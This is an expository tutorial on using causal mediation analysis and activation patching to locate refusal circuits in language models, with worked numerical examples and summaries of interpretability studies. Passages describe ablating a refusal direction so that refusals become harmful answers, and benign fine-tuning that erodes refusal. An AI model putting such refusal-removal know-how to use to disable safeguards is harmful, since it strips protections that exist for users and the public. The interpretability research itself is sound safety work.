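# Mediation analysis for locating safety circuits in language models: total effects, indirect effects and do-interventions

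## What mediation analysis asks about a model's safety behaviour

Mediation analysis is a statistical method for dividing a cause's effect among the routes it takes. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how much of a treatment's effect on patients passes through an intermediate step, such as a change in their habits. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, apply the same method to language models. There the cause is a change in the prompt, the effect is a change in the reply, and the intermediate step is the activity of some part of the network.

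Developers train chat models to decline requests for dangerous help. Such a model refuses to explain how to forge a passport but explains how to renew one, although the two prompts differ by only one word. Mediation analysis is used to find which internal part of the model carries the effect of that word on the response, and how much of the effect it carries. The answer bears on how far anyone should trust the refusal. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out that a refusal may depend on an internal concept of toxicity or on something that merely tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. They expect the first kind to generalise much more safely, but we cannot distinguish the two kinds of model using a test set on which both refuse correctly.

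### Treatment, mediator and outcome

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the standard illustration. A drug gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug is the treatment, recovery is the outcome, and aspirin is the mediator, meaning that the treatment changes it and it in turn affects the outcome. An ordinary trial, which compares treated with untreated patients, measures the drug's direct effect and its effect through aspirin together. That combined effect is the right measure for deciding whether to prescribe the drug, given how people already use aspirin. A manufacturer who hopes to remove the headache needs to know how well the drug would work if each patient took only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

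The treatment, a, is the request about forging a passport, and the baseline, a′, is the request about renewing one. The mediator, M, might be the output of one attention head. The outcome, Y, has to be a number. A common choice is the log-odds that the reply begins as a refusal, which is high when an opening such as "I can't" is much more likely than one such as "Sure". *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) uses this approach. It pairs harmful prompts with minimally different harmless ones, runs the model on both, and then inserts activations (the numbers a component computes during a run) from the harmless run into the harmful one to see how much the output changes.

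Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, set out the problem of separating the two effects for epidemiologists. Pearl's paper gave definitions that hold in nonlinear systems. In his book a year earlier, he had judged that the indirect effect had no operational meaning, because an experimenter can block the indirect route by holding the mediator constant, but there is no variable to hold constant that would block the direct route. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought mediation analysis to language models in a study of gender bias, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

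### The parts of a transformer that can be mediators

A transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two modules. The attention module moves information between positions; it consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern of positions to draw on. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on one position at a time. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

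h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ. After the last layer, the vector equals the original token embedding plus every update, and the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. This description comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

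The word "forge" is in the middle of the prompt, while the model computes the first word of its reply at the last position. Only attention moves information between positions, so the difference between "forge" and "renew" must pass through at least one attention head to affect whether the reply begins with a refusal.

An analyst can pick a mediator at several scales. The coarsest is the whole residual stream at one layer, across all positions. Mueller and colleagues call this a causal bottleneck because everything later in the model depends on it. Replacing it with its values from another prompt gives exactly that prompt's output, so the indirect effect through it always equals the total effect and doesn't help locate the behaviour. Attention heads are more informative, and there are few enough to test one by one (144 in the smallest standard version of GPT-2 and 1,200 in the largest), but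 a single head usually has several unrelated functions.

A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector. Neurons are far more numerous than heads, and most of them respond to several unrelated things. Concepts often lie along a direction instead, a weighted combination of many neurons, so one number (how far the activation extends along the direction) can represent the concept. The most important example here is the refusal direction, which runs from a model's average activation on harmless requests to its average activation on harmful ones. There are infinitely many directions, so the analyst has to fit them to data, and the fit can pick up a pattern that the model doesn't rely on. Learned features are directions that a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, finds without labels by learning to rebuild activations from a small number of active features at a time.

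The whole residual stream carries all of the prompt's influence to later layers, but no single module does. Suppose we replace the output of one attention head in layer ℓ with its output on the harmless prompt. The addition above still includes the other heads' outputs and h(ℓ), which every earlier layer has shaped under the harmful prompt, and later layers receive the sum. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this holds for every head and every MLP by construction. The route around a component, which carries information about the same prompt, is therefore part of the transformer's architecture, whereas a direct route around the aspirin in the medical case is a hypothesis about pharmacology.

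Researchers rarely study one component alone. They treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they propose carries out the behaviour. A safety circuit is a proposal about which heads, MLPs or directions jointly turn a harmful request into a refusal. Researchers base such proposals on measurements from mediation analysis.

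### Reading a value and forcing it

Suppose an analyst finds an activation M that is high on nearly every prompt the model refuses and low on nearly every prompt it answers. She has sorted runs by the value M happened to take and compared their outcomes Y. This is conditioning on M, and it estimates P(Y | M = m). A do-intervention, written do(M = m), instead sets M to m whatever the prompt and lets everything after it recompute. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the intervention on the graph as replacing the function that normally computes M with a constant, which removes every arrow into M and leaves the arrows out of it unchanged.

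A toy model shows that an activation can predict refusal perfectly without causing it. Let x be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The model computes two activations, M₁ = x and M₂ = x, and refuses exactly when M₂ = 1. Then P(refusal | M₁ = 1) = 1, but setting M₁ to 0 on a harmful request doesn't change the output, because the output depends only on M₂. M₁ and refusal are correlated only because the request is a common cause of both.

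The usual tool for conditioning is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the prompt from an activation. Probes for harmfulness can work extremely well even on a model that complies with most harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on eight aligned chat models, froze the probes, and applied them to 138 versions of the models that had been trained further on ordinary, harmless data, which often weakens refusal as a side effect. At the last token of the request, the frozen probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts in every version, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 (1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance). Yet one version complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, so the information in the activation at that token was not sufficient for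 refusal.

At a later position, the last token before the reply begins, Cao and colleagues instead found that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts shrank as compliance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across the 138 versions. This suggests that whether the model complies is determined at this token, but the evidence still comes from conditioning, since the extra training changed both the activation and the behaviour. A probe for the length of the request, which has nothing to do with harm, also lost separation at this token in every version. Cao and colleagues limit their claim to what information the model's states carry.

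Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, add a reason to expect models to contain information they don't use. They compared 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse. Harmfulness was already readable in the models before that stage, and post-training did not systematically make it more readable. But in all 18 pairs, post-training widened the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in how strongly MLP updates favoured refusal words over compliance words. A network that learns from a huge body of text will represent many distinctions, including harmful versus harmless, even if no one has yet trained it to act on them.

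Testing whether a model uses an activation requires changing it. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, ran this test on models that accept spoken requests. At each of several layers, they fitted a direction that separates harmful from benign prompts. In their main model, the direction separated the two groups almost perfectly at every tested layer of the language model, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. They then removed the direction at one layer at a time and measured the change in the refusal margin, which compares refusal and compliance openings in the first token of the reply on a log scale. The margin changed by about −0.10 at an early layer and by −7.10 at a middle layer, about seventy times as much, even though the direction separated the prompts about equally well at both.

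The same split appears among learned features. *Decodability is Not Causality*, a 2026 study of how models judge statements true or false, found that perturbing features only the probe relied on changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour, while perturbing some other features changed both. The probe therefore gives weight to some causally relevant features, but its weights do not show which ones they are.

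### An outcome that combines two inputs

Mediation analysis forces the mediator to the value it takes on the other input. M(a′) is the mediator's value when the model runs on the baseline input a′, so Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when the model runs on the treatment input a while the mediator keeps its baseline value. For example, the model could run on the request about forging a passport with one head set to its value from the request about renewing one. Conversely, Y(a′, M(a)) is the outcome when the model runs on the harmless request with that head set to its value from the harmful request. When the two inputs are the same, the run is an ordinary one, so Y(a, M(a)) equals Y(a). The total, direct and indirect effects are all differences between Y(a), Y(a′), Y(a, M(a′)) and Y(a′, M(a)).

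M(a′) is specific to each individual case, unlike a setting that an experimenter prescribes for everyone. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If an experimenter prescribes a fixed dose of aspirin, the drug cures this patient. If the aspirin is instead held at the level the patient would have chosen without the drug, which is none, the drug has no effect. Both effects are legitimate to ask about, but only the second question is about mediation.

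In medicine the second question has no direct experimental answer. Nobody can give a patient the drug and at the same time observe how much aspirin that patient would have taken without it. Even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient goes through both conditions in turn, does not separate the direct from the indirect effect without special assumptions, as Robins and Greenland showed. Analysts therefore combine averages from different groups of people. If m runs over the possible aspirin doses, they compute

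average of Y(a, M(a′)) = Σₘ [average of Y(a, m)] × P(M(a′) = m)

We can estimate the first factor from one randomised experiment and the second from another. The formula is valid only if we assume cross-world independence. This means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the dose a patient would take without the drug is statistically independent of how that patient would fare on the drug at any given dose.

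This can fail badly, as a hypothetical population shows. Half the patients take aspirin even when untreated, and the drug works for them only without aspirin. The other half take no aspirin when untreated, and the drug works for them only with it. If everyone gets the drug while their aspirin use is held at its untreated level, nobody recovers. But in experiments, half the patients given the drug would recover with aspirin, half would recover without it, and half the untreated patients would take aspirin. The formula would therefore give a recovery rate of one half when the true rate is zero, and the error can't be detected from these averages.

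The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that "no physical experiment can ensure" the cross-world independence assumption. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, find that it is also hard to justify from background knowledge. They give a practical example in which it fails even though the treatment affects no other common cause of the mediator and the outcome. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still ranks it as the most controversial assumption in mediation analysis.

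This problem does not arise with a language model. The weights stay fixed and a run leaves no trace on the next one, so an analyst can put the same model through both conditions. The analyst first runs the model on the harmless request and records the head's output. The analyst then runs it on the harmful request, replaces the head's output with the recorded value, and lets the later layers recompute. The outcome of this second run is Y(a, M(a′)) for that pair of prompts. In the invented population, the same procedure would return zero for every individual. Once M(a′) is recorded as a list of numbers, the nested expression is an ordinary do-intervention, do(M = that list), on a run with input a. Y must be calculated from the model's output probabilities and not from a randomly sampled reply, which would reintroduce chance.

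McGrath and colleagues describe causal analysis of a language model as almost the reverse of most causal analysis elsewhere. The analyst knows the causal model down to each parameter, can intervene at will and can read every variable at once. The difficulty is that there are enormous numbers of parameters and hardly any of them has an obvious meaning, whereas in medicine someone can propose aspirin as a mediator because people know what aspirin is.

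### What exact computation leaves open

An effect measured correctly for one pair of prompts, one component and one outcome can still fail to answer the question about safety. Foo and Lee varied these choices and reported the results. Their original benign prompts came from templates, while the harmful ones were naturally phrased commands, so the direction between the two groups partly reflected phrasing. When they refitted the direction with natural benign prompts, the effect at the middle layer shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. It was still much larger than the effect at the early layer, so the comparison between layers held. If a harmless prompt differs from the harmful one in tone, length or grammar, the measured effect combines those differences with the difference in harmfulness.

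The choice of mediator matters just as much. Removing the direction at that early layer alone did almost nothing, but when Foo and Lee removed the directions from eight consecutive layers starting there, the margin fell by 6.01. The single removal may have had little effect because later layers restored what it took away. However, the last of the eight layers also has a large effect by itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much the earlier ones contributed. Either way, a small effect for one component is weak evidence that the model does not use the information in it.

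The choice of outcome matters because a shift in the first token does not necessarily change the reply. In four of the models, Foo and Lee removed a direction at a layer with a large effect, and the margin moved by similar amounts. Yet three quarters of the original refusals became harmful answers in one model and none did in another, a difference that the change in margin alone would not have shown. The second model started from a higher margin, which may explain part of this.

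The intervention may also force the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. When an analyst copies a head's output from the harmless run into the harmful one, the later layers receive a sum that is mostly about forging passports and partly about renewing them. The model still computes an output, but the analyst cannot tell from that output whether the intervention has exposed a mechanism the model ordinarily uses or a reaction to a state that would never otherwise occur.

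## Total, direct and indirect effects, with a worked example

### Four runs of one model

Analysing one component takes at most four runs of the model: two ordinary runs, Y(a) and Y(a′), and two patched runs, Y(a′, M(a)) and Y(a, M(a′)), in which the component is set to its value from the other prompt.

The total effect compares the two ordinary runs:

total effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)

Getting from Y(a′) to Y(a) takes two changes, one to the prompt and one to the component's value. Ordinarily they happen together, but an analyst can make either without the other:

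natural indirect effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

natural direct effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)

A direct effect is one that does not pass through the chosen component, though it may pass through hundreds of others. In Pearl's hiring example, the treatment is an applicant's sex and the mediator is the applicant's qualifications. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect is the change if employers still treated the applications as men's but the men had women's qualifications.

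Suppose the analyst has changed the prompt and held the component at its baseline value, which gives Y(a, M(a′)). Letting the component take its treated value completes the move to Y(a), and this last step is the total indirect effect:

total indirect effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Adding it to the natural direct effect cancels Y(a, M(a′)) and leaves Y(a) − Y(a′), so

total effect = natural direct effect + total indirect effect

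This is true of any model, however nonlinear, and of any outcome that is a number.

The natural and total indirect effects both measure what happens when the component's value changes. They differ in which prompt the rest of the model is processing at the time. If the component adds the same amount to the outcome in both settings, they are equal. If not, the difference between them is the interaction:

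interaction = total indirect effect − natural indirect effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

Replacing the total indirect effect with the natural indirect effect plus the interaction gives the three-part version:

total effect = natural direct effect + natural indirect effect + interaction

Readers who know regression may find another form easier. Let p be 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let c be 1 if the component has its value from the harmful prompt and 0 otherwise. All four runs then fit

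Y = Y(a′) + (natural direct effect × p) + (natural indirect effect × c) + (interaction × p × c)

The interaction is the coefficient on the product p × c, so it contributes only when both are 1.

### A constructed refusal example

This example uses invented numbers. The mediator is one attention head, and the outcome is the log-odds that the reply begins as a refusal. On the harmful request, Y(a) = 5, a 99.3% chance of refusal. On the harmless request, Y(a′) = −4, or 1.8%. Setting the head to its value from the harmful request during the harmless run gives Y(a′, M(a)) = −1, or 27%. Setting it to its value from the harmless request during the harmful run gives Y(a, M(a′)) = 1, or 73%.

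The total effect is 5 − (−4) = 9. The natural indirect effect is −1 − (−4) = 3, so the head alone moves the harmless run a third of the way to the harmful run's log-odds of refusal, and the model would still probably comply. The natural direct effect is 1 − (−4) = 5. The total indirect effect is 5 − 1 = 4, so the harmful run loses 4 units of log-odds without the head's contribution, and the model would still probably refuse. The interaction is 4 − 3 = 1, because the head contributes one unit more when the rest of the model is also processing a harmful request.

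Now keep both ordinary runs as they are, so that the total effect stays at 9, and change only the two patched runs.

| | First example | Either route is enough | Both routes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Y(a′) | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | 1 | 4 | −4 |
| Total effect | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Natural indirect effect | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Natural direct effect | 5 | 8 | 0 |
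| Total indirect effect | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Interaction | 1 | −7 | 9 |

With both patched runs at 4, the head alone brings the chance of refusal on the harmless request to 98%, and so does the rest of the model without the head. An analyst who only removes the head's contribution from the harmful run will measure an effect of 1 and may conclude that the head hardly matters. One who only adds it to the harmless run will measure 8 and may conclude that the head is nearly the whole mechanism. Both measurements are correct. The interaction is −7 because the head and the rest of the model duplicate each other, so adding their separate effects counts most of the refusal twice.

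With both patched runs at −4, neither route has any effect alone, and the total effect is entirely interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of this from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the treatment works.

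The three models give the same ordinary outputs to the two prompts, but they would respond very differently to damage. If later training disabled the head's response to harmful requests, the model in the middle column would still refuse this request, while the model in the last column would comply.

Whether the interaction counts as mediation is partly a matter of convention. The total indirect effect includes it, but one could equally add it to the direct effect, which in the first example would split the total of 9 into 3 and 6 instead of 4 and 5. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that it deserves attention in its own right because it can correspond to a recognisable process. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but in their simplified account it heals if the reflux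 stops. The mediator, inflammation, therefore causes cancer only while the reflux continues, which is interaction. Radiation damage to the gonads is permanent and causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, so its effect is pure mediation. The corresponding question for refusal is whether a head's output can trigger a refusal on a harmless request or only strengthens one when other parts of the model have also responded to harm.

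Researchers usually average these effects over many pairs of prompts. The decompositions still hold for averages, because they involve only addition and subtraction, but the averages can show a pattern that no individual pair has. Suppose half of the pairs behave like the middle column and half like the last. The average natural direct and indirect effects are then 4 each, the average total indirect effect is 5 and the average interaction is 1, much like the first example. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) includes a case in which the natural indirect effect is +1 for half of the population and −1 for the other half, so it averages zero. The spread across pairs is therefore worth reporting along with the mean.

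### One name for two quantities

Pearl's natural indirect effect holds the input at the baseline. Several recent papers use the same name for the total indirect effect, which holds the input at the treatment. *MediPFN* (2026), a paper on statistical estimation, defines the natural indirect effect as the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), where 1 is the treatment and 0 the baseline. *Causal Inference for Preprocessed Outcomes with an Application to Functional Connectivity* (2026) uses the same definition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use it in their work on language models, and they call Pearl's quantity the "pure indirect effect". They chose this convention because interpretability researchers more often use noising, which copies baseline values into the treated run.

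The terms "pure" and "total", which go back to Robins and Greenland, avoid the ambiguity. Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021) list a pure and a total version of both the direct and the indirect effect in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*. Most of the 174 epidemiological studies they reviewed did not check for an interaction between the treatment and the mediator, so those studies could not have shown whether the choice of version mattered.

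A paper's formula shows which indirect effect it measured. An indirect effect is always a difference between two outcomes with the same input but different mediator values. If the input is the baseline, as in Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the paper measured the natural indirect effect as Pearl defined it. If the input is the treatment, as in Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), it measured the total indirect effect. Where a paper gives no formula, readers can usually tell from the description of the experiment which run received activations from the other. Copying treated values into the baseline run (denoising) gives the natural indirect effect, and copying baseline values into the treated run (noising) gives the total indirect effect.

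The decomposition also helps identify which indirect effect a paper reports. If a paper's direct effect keeps the mediator at its baseline value, and the paper states that the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total, without an interaction term or an assumption of linearity, then its indirect effect must be the total one. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, are unusually explicit about this. They tested whether models recognise that "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Lin laughed, whereas "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" need not mean that Lin pushed one alone. They note that what they call the natural indirect effect is Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect, and that Vig and colleagues had measured the pure one. They present the exact sum as a property of effects on a log-odds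 scale, but the cancellation derived above works on any scale where effects are differences, provided that the analyst pairs the natural direct effect with the total indirect effect.

Before applying any of this, a reader has to establish which prompt the paper treats as the treatment, because the labels "clean" and "corrupted" don't settle it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the clean input as the treatment. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, treat it as the baseline. They start from a person's actual record and ask what changes if the record gives a different race. They also keep Pearl's definition, so the two papers use opposite definitions and opposite labels. These differences cancel. In both papers, the "natural indirect effect" comes from copying an activation from the corrupted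 run into the clean run, and the formulas differ only in sign.

This follows from a theorem in Pearl's paper. The total effect of moving from baseline to treatment equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse move. In the first constructed example, the reverse move starts at the harmful request, and its natural indirect effect is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a) = 1 − 5 = −4. The natural direct effect is 5, so the total effect is 5 − (−4) = 9. The total indirect effect is thus Pearl's natural indirect effect with the two prompts swapped and the sign reversed.

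Exchanging the prompts can also reverse a conclusion stated in words. In the last column of the table, turning a harmless request into a harmful one has a total effect of 9, made up of a natural direct effect of 0 and a total indirect effect of 9, so all of the effect seems to pass through the head. If we instead take the harmless request as the treatment, the total effect is −9, the natural direct effect is −9 and the total indirect effect is 0, so none of it seems to. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) calls such a reversal a mediation paradox. In its example, smoking more causes heart disease entirely by raising blood pressure, yet smoking less prevents heart disease entirely by other means. The paper proposes new measures to avoid the problem. Reporting the interaction separately also helps, because its formula is symmetric in the two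 prompts and gives 9 either way.

The choice of version can change the measured effect substantially. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) patched the same heads in both directions across five models. Patching accounted for 19.5–34.6% of a gap between harmful and neutral runs in one direction and 39.4–70.6% in the other.

### The proportion mediated

Papers often divide an indirect effect by the total effect and report the result as a percentage, called the proportion mediated. This percentage depends on which indirect effect is in the numerator. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* uses the total indirect effect, which is the sum of the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction. In the first constructed example this gives 4/9, or 44%, while Pearl's version gives 3/9, or 33%. The same two calculations give 11% and 89% when either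 route is enough, and 100% and 0% when both are needed.

The percentages for direct and indirect effects also need not add up to 100%. In the case where either route is enough, the natural indirect effect and the natural direct effect are each 89% of the total effect. Ban and colleagues found one neuron in DeBERTa-v2-xlarge with an average total indirect effect of 0.67, which is 79% of the average total effect of 0.86. The other neurons are not limited to sharing the remaining 21%, because several neurons that depend on one another can each have a large total indirect effect.

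The percentage is hardest to interpret when two routes have opposite effects. Suppose a harmful request raises the refusal log-odds by 10 through one head and lowers them by 6 through the rest of the model, with no interaction. The total effect is 4, so the head's share is 250% and the rest of the model's share is −150%. The documentation of *manymome*, a statistical package, describes this proportion as uninterpretable when the effects have different signs, and the package computes it only if all the signs agree.

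If the opposing route lowers the log-odds by 9.9 instead of 6, the total effect falls to 0.1 and the head's share rises to 10,000%, even though the head has not changed. If it lowers them by exactly 10, the total effect is zero and the share is undefined. The model then treats the harmful and harmless requests alike, so a test of its replies would show no response to harm, even though the head still produces a strong one that the opposing route cancels. A total effect near zero is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role in refusal.

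A small total effect also makes the proportion mediated hard to estimate. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, which covers a method that uses genetic variation as a natural experiment, reports simulations in which the estimated proportion was implausible when the true total effect was zero and had a very large standard deviation when the total effect was weak. Patching has no measurement noise for a single pair of prompts, but an average over several pairs varies with the sample. Suppose the indirect effect is 3 in each of two pairs and the total effects are 9 and 0.1. The mean of the two shares is about 1,517%, while the summed indirect effect divided by the summed total effect is about 66%. The second calculation is much more stable, but the effects in log-odds should accompany either one.

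### Fixing the component at one chosen value

All the natural effects use values that the component actually took on one of the two prompts, so the value differs from pair to pair. The controlled direct effect uses a single value m that the analyst chooses for every input:

controlled direct effect at m = Y(a, m) − Y(a′, m)

For a single pair of prompts, the natural direct effect is the controlled direct effect with m set to M(a′). Over a dataset, the two differ because no single m matches the value the component would take on every harmless request. Pearl shows that in simple models without confounding, the average natural direct effect is a weighted average of controlled direct effects, with each m weighted by how often the mediator takes that value under the baseline.

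To extend the first constructed example, suppose that setting the head's output to zero gives 2 on the harmful request and −5 on the harmless one. The controlled direct effect at zero is 7, whereas the natural direct effect was 5. The difference of −2 is what Ikram and VanderWeele call the reference interaction. It arises because the head's ordinary output on a harmless request is not zero, and the effect of the prompt depends on that output. In the form given by *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*,

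reference interaction = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) − Y(a, m) + Y(a′, m)

which here is 1 − (−4) − 2 + (−5) = −2. The total effect then has four parts: 7 for the controlled direct effect, −2 for the reference interaction, 1 for the interaction through the mediator and 3 for the natural indirect effect.

Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not generally give the effect that the head mediates. Here the difference is 2, whereas the natural indirect effect is 3 and the total indirect effect is 4. The difference can be nonzero even for a head that mediates nothing. Suppose a head's output is identical on both requests. Copying its value from one run to the other changes nothing, so both indirect effects are zero. But later layers may need that constant output in order to respond to harm. Setting it to zero would then shrink the difference between the two requests, and an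 analyst who relied on the subtraction would wrongly conclude that the head carries information distinguishing them.

Anderson and colleagues measured both controlled and natural effects in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, here about urinary infections and reoffending. To find the layers responsible for the effect of race, they set each layer's contribution to zero in turn and recorded how much the average size of that effect fell. This amounts to comparing the total effect with a controlled direct effect at zero. The largest reduction, at layer 10, was only 1.6%. They then patched that layer's activations between the actual and altered records to measure natural direct and indirect effects. The 1.6% is not an estimate of either indirect effect, and such a small reduction does not rule out a larger indirect effect.

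The controlled direct effect is still the right quantity for some purposes. A developer may want to know how much of the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones would remain if a component stopped working on every prompt. This question holds the component at one fixed value, much as a doctor might ask how well a drug works if every patient avoids aspirin. Rijnhart and colleagues say that the researcher should pick a value with clinical or policy relevance. Zero may be such a value for a component that might fail altogether, but there is no particular reason to treat it as an attention head's normal or neutral state.

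### Gender bias in GPT-2

In their founding study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues used the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" as the outcome. For the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. On the scale used in the refusal example, the same change is a difference of about 4.5 in the log-odds of "he" against "she".

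Their indirect effect has Pearl's form. The prompt still contains "nurse", but the mediator takes the value it had when "man" replaced "nurse". The effect is again the new ratio divided by the original one, minus 1.

The attention experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was screaming", which fits the farmer, and "was caring", which fits the nurse. The treatment changed "she" to "he". The mediators were attention weights, which determine how strongly each head draws on each earlier word. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5 (numbered from zero).

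Vig and colleagues chose the 10 heads one at a time, each time adding the one that increased the effect most, and they report that many of the remaining heads reduced it. The 10 heads therefore match a net effect in which other heads partly cancel one another, and the other 134 may still be active. They also compared the 10 heads with the effect of all the attention weights, not with the total effect, part of which took other routes, such as the representation of the pronoun itself. Finally, they dropped prompts with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one, which left 87 of 160 for this model. This avoids small denominators, but the findings then describe only prompts on which the model clearly showed the bias.

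They also found that the natural direct and indirect effects added up to nearly the total effect, both for the most influential heads individually and for all heads together. The definitions don't guarantee this for a nonlinear network. As a check, they compared the effect of changing each head's attention under "he" with the effect of changing it under "she", across heads and examples. A straight line fitted to the points had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variance, so the interaction was small on average but varied somewhat between individual cases.

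By contrast, the indirect effects of individual neurons in the same model, on prompts like the one about the nurse, summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, though some of the gap arises because effects are measured as ratios, so many small independent multipliers compound.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the near-additivity for attention heads to the similarity of the two prompts. They prove that the size of the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the component's output changes between the prompts, how much everything that bypasses the component changes, and how sharply the later layers' response curves over that range. Swapping one pronoun changes the first two only a little. Even so, in their test on gender bias, the two versions of the indirect effect gave only moderately similar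 rankings of heads, with a rank correlation of 0.60.

The near-additivity that Vig and colleagues found may not carry over to refusal. The average total effect in the pronoun experiment was 0.25, meaning that the ratio between the two continuations rose by about a quarter. But a single word that turns a compliant reply into a refusal changes the odds by orders of magnitude, and the activations in later layers may differ greatly even if the prompts look almost identical. An analyst of refusal should therefore run all four conditions and calculate the interaction.

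## Choosing the prompts to compare and the outcome to measure

Running all four conditions gives exact effects, but only for the two prompts and the outcome the analyst chose. Suppose an attention head responds to chemistry, dangerous or not, and its output makes refusal somewhat more likely. The harmful prompt asks how to make a toxic gas, and the harmless one asks how to make onion soup. Copying the head's value from the harmful run into the harmless run raises the log-odds of refusal by 3. If the harmless prompt instead asks why a gas expands as it warms, the head's output is nearly the same in both runs, so its effect is close to 0. Both measurements are correct, but the soup prompt differs from the harmful prompt in topic as well as harmfulness, and the head responds to the topic.

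If two prompts differ in topic as well as harmfulness, it is a mistake to describe the effect of exchanging one for the other as an effect of harmfulness alone. Statisticians would call topic a confounder if it influenced both which prompt the model received and how the model replied. In activation patching the analyst chooses the prompts, so topic can't bias the measured effect of the exchange itself.

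### What each kind of comparison holds constant

The two prompts in a single-word pair are identical except for one word. *From Detection to Refusal* compares prompts about how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items, and *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) compares prompts about how to make a bomb or a cake. If both words also take up the same number of tokens, every position in one run has a counterpart in the other, which makes patching straightforward. The interaction also tends to stay small because so little else changes. But a bomb and a cake differ in more ways than how dangerous they are. Averaging over many pairs removes differences specific to individual words, but not differences that all the pairs share, such as when every harmful word names a weapon. Single-word pairs also leave out requests in which each word is harmless and only the combination is harmful.

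Matched rewrites cover longer and less obvious requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used a language model to list the harmless events in a harmful request, then rewrite the request to keep those events and remove the harm. It then checked that GPT-4o would answer the rewrite. The model under study may still refuse it, because harmless material can also trigger refusals, which is the paper's subject. If the model refuses both versions, the total effect is small, and the comparison doesn't measure what the shared context contributes to refusal. Rewrites also tend to change the prompt's length, so token positions no longer line up.

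A harmful request can be compared with more than one kind of harmless prompt. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairs to models that have complied with a harmful request, pairs each request with ten harmless prompts. Five keep the request's structure but replace its intent, and five reuse its harmful words in benign or informational contexts. The benchmark uses these prompts to test for over-refusal, but they would also suit mediation analysis. A head that responds to the word "bomb" should have a large effect when the harmless prompt is about a cake and a small one when it is about the history of bomb disposal. A head that responds to what the user wants to do should have a sizeable effect in both comparisons.

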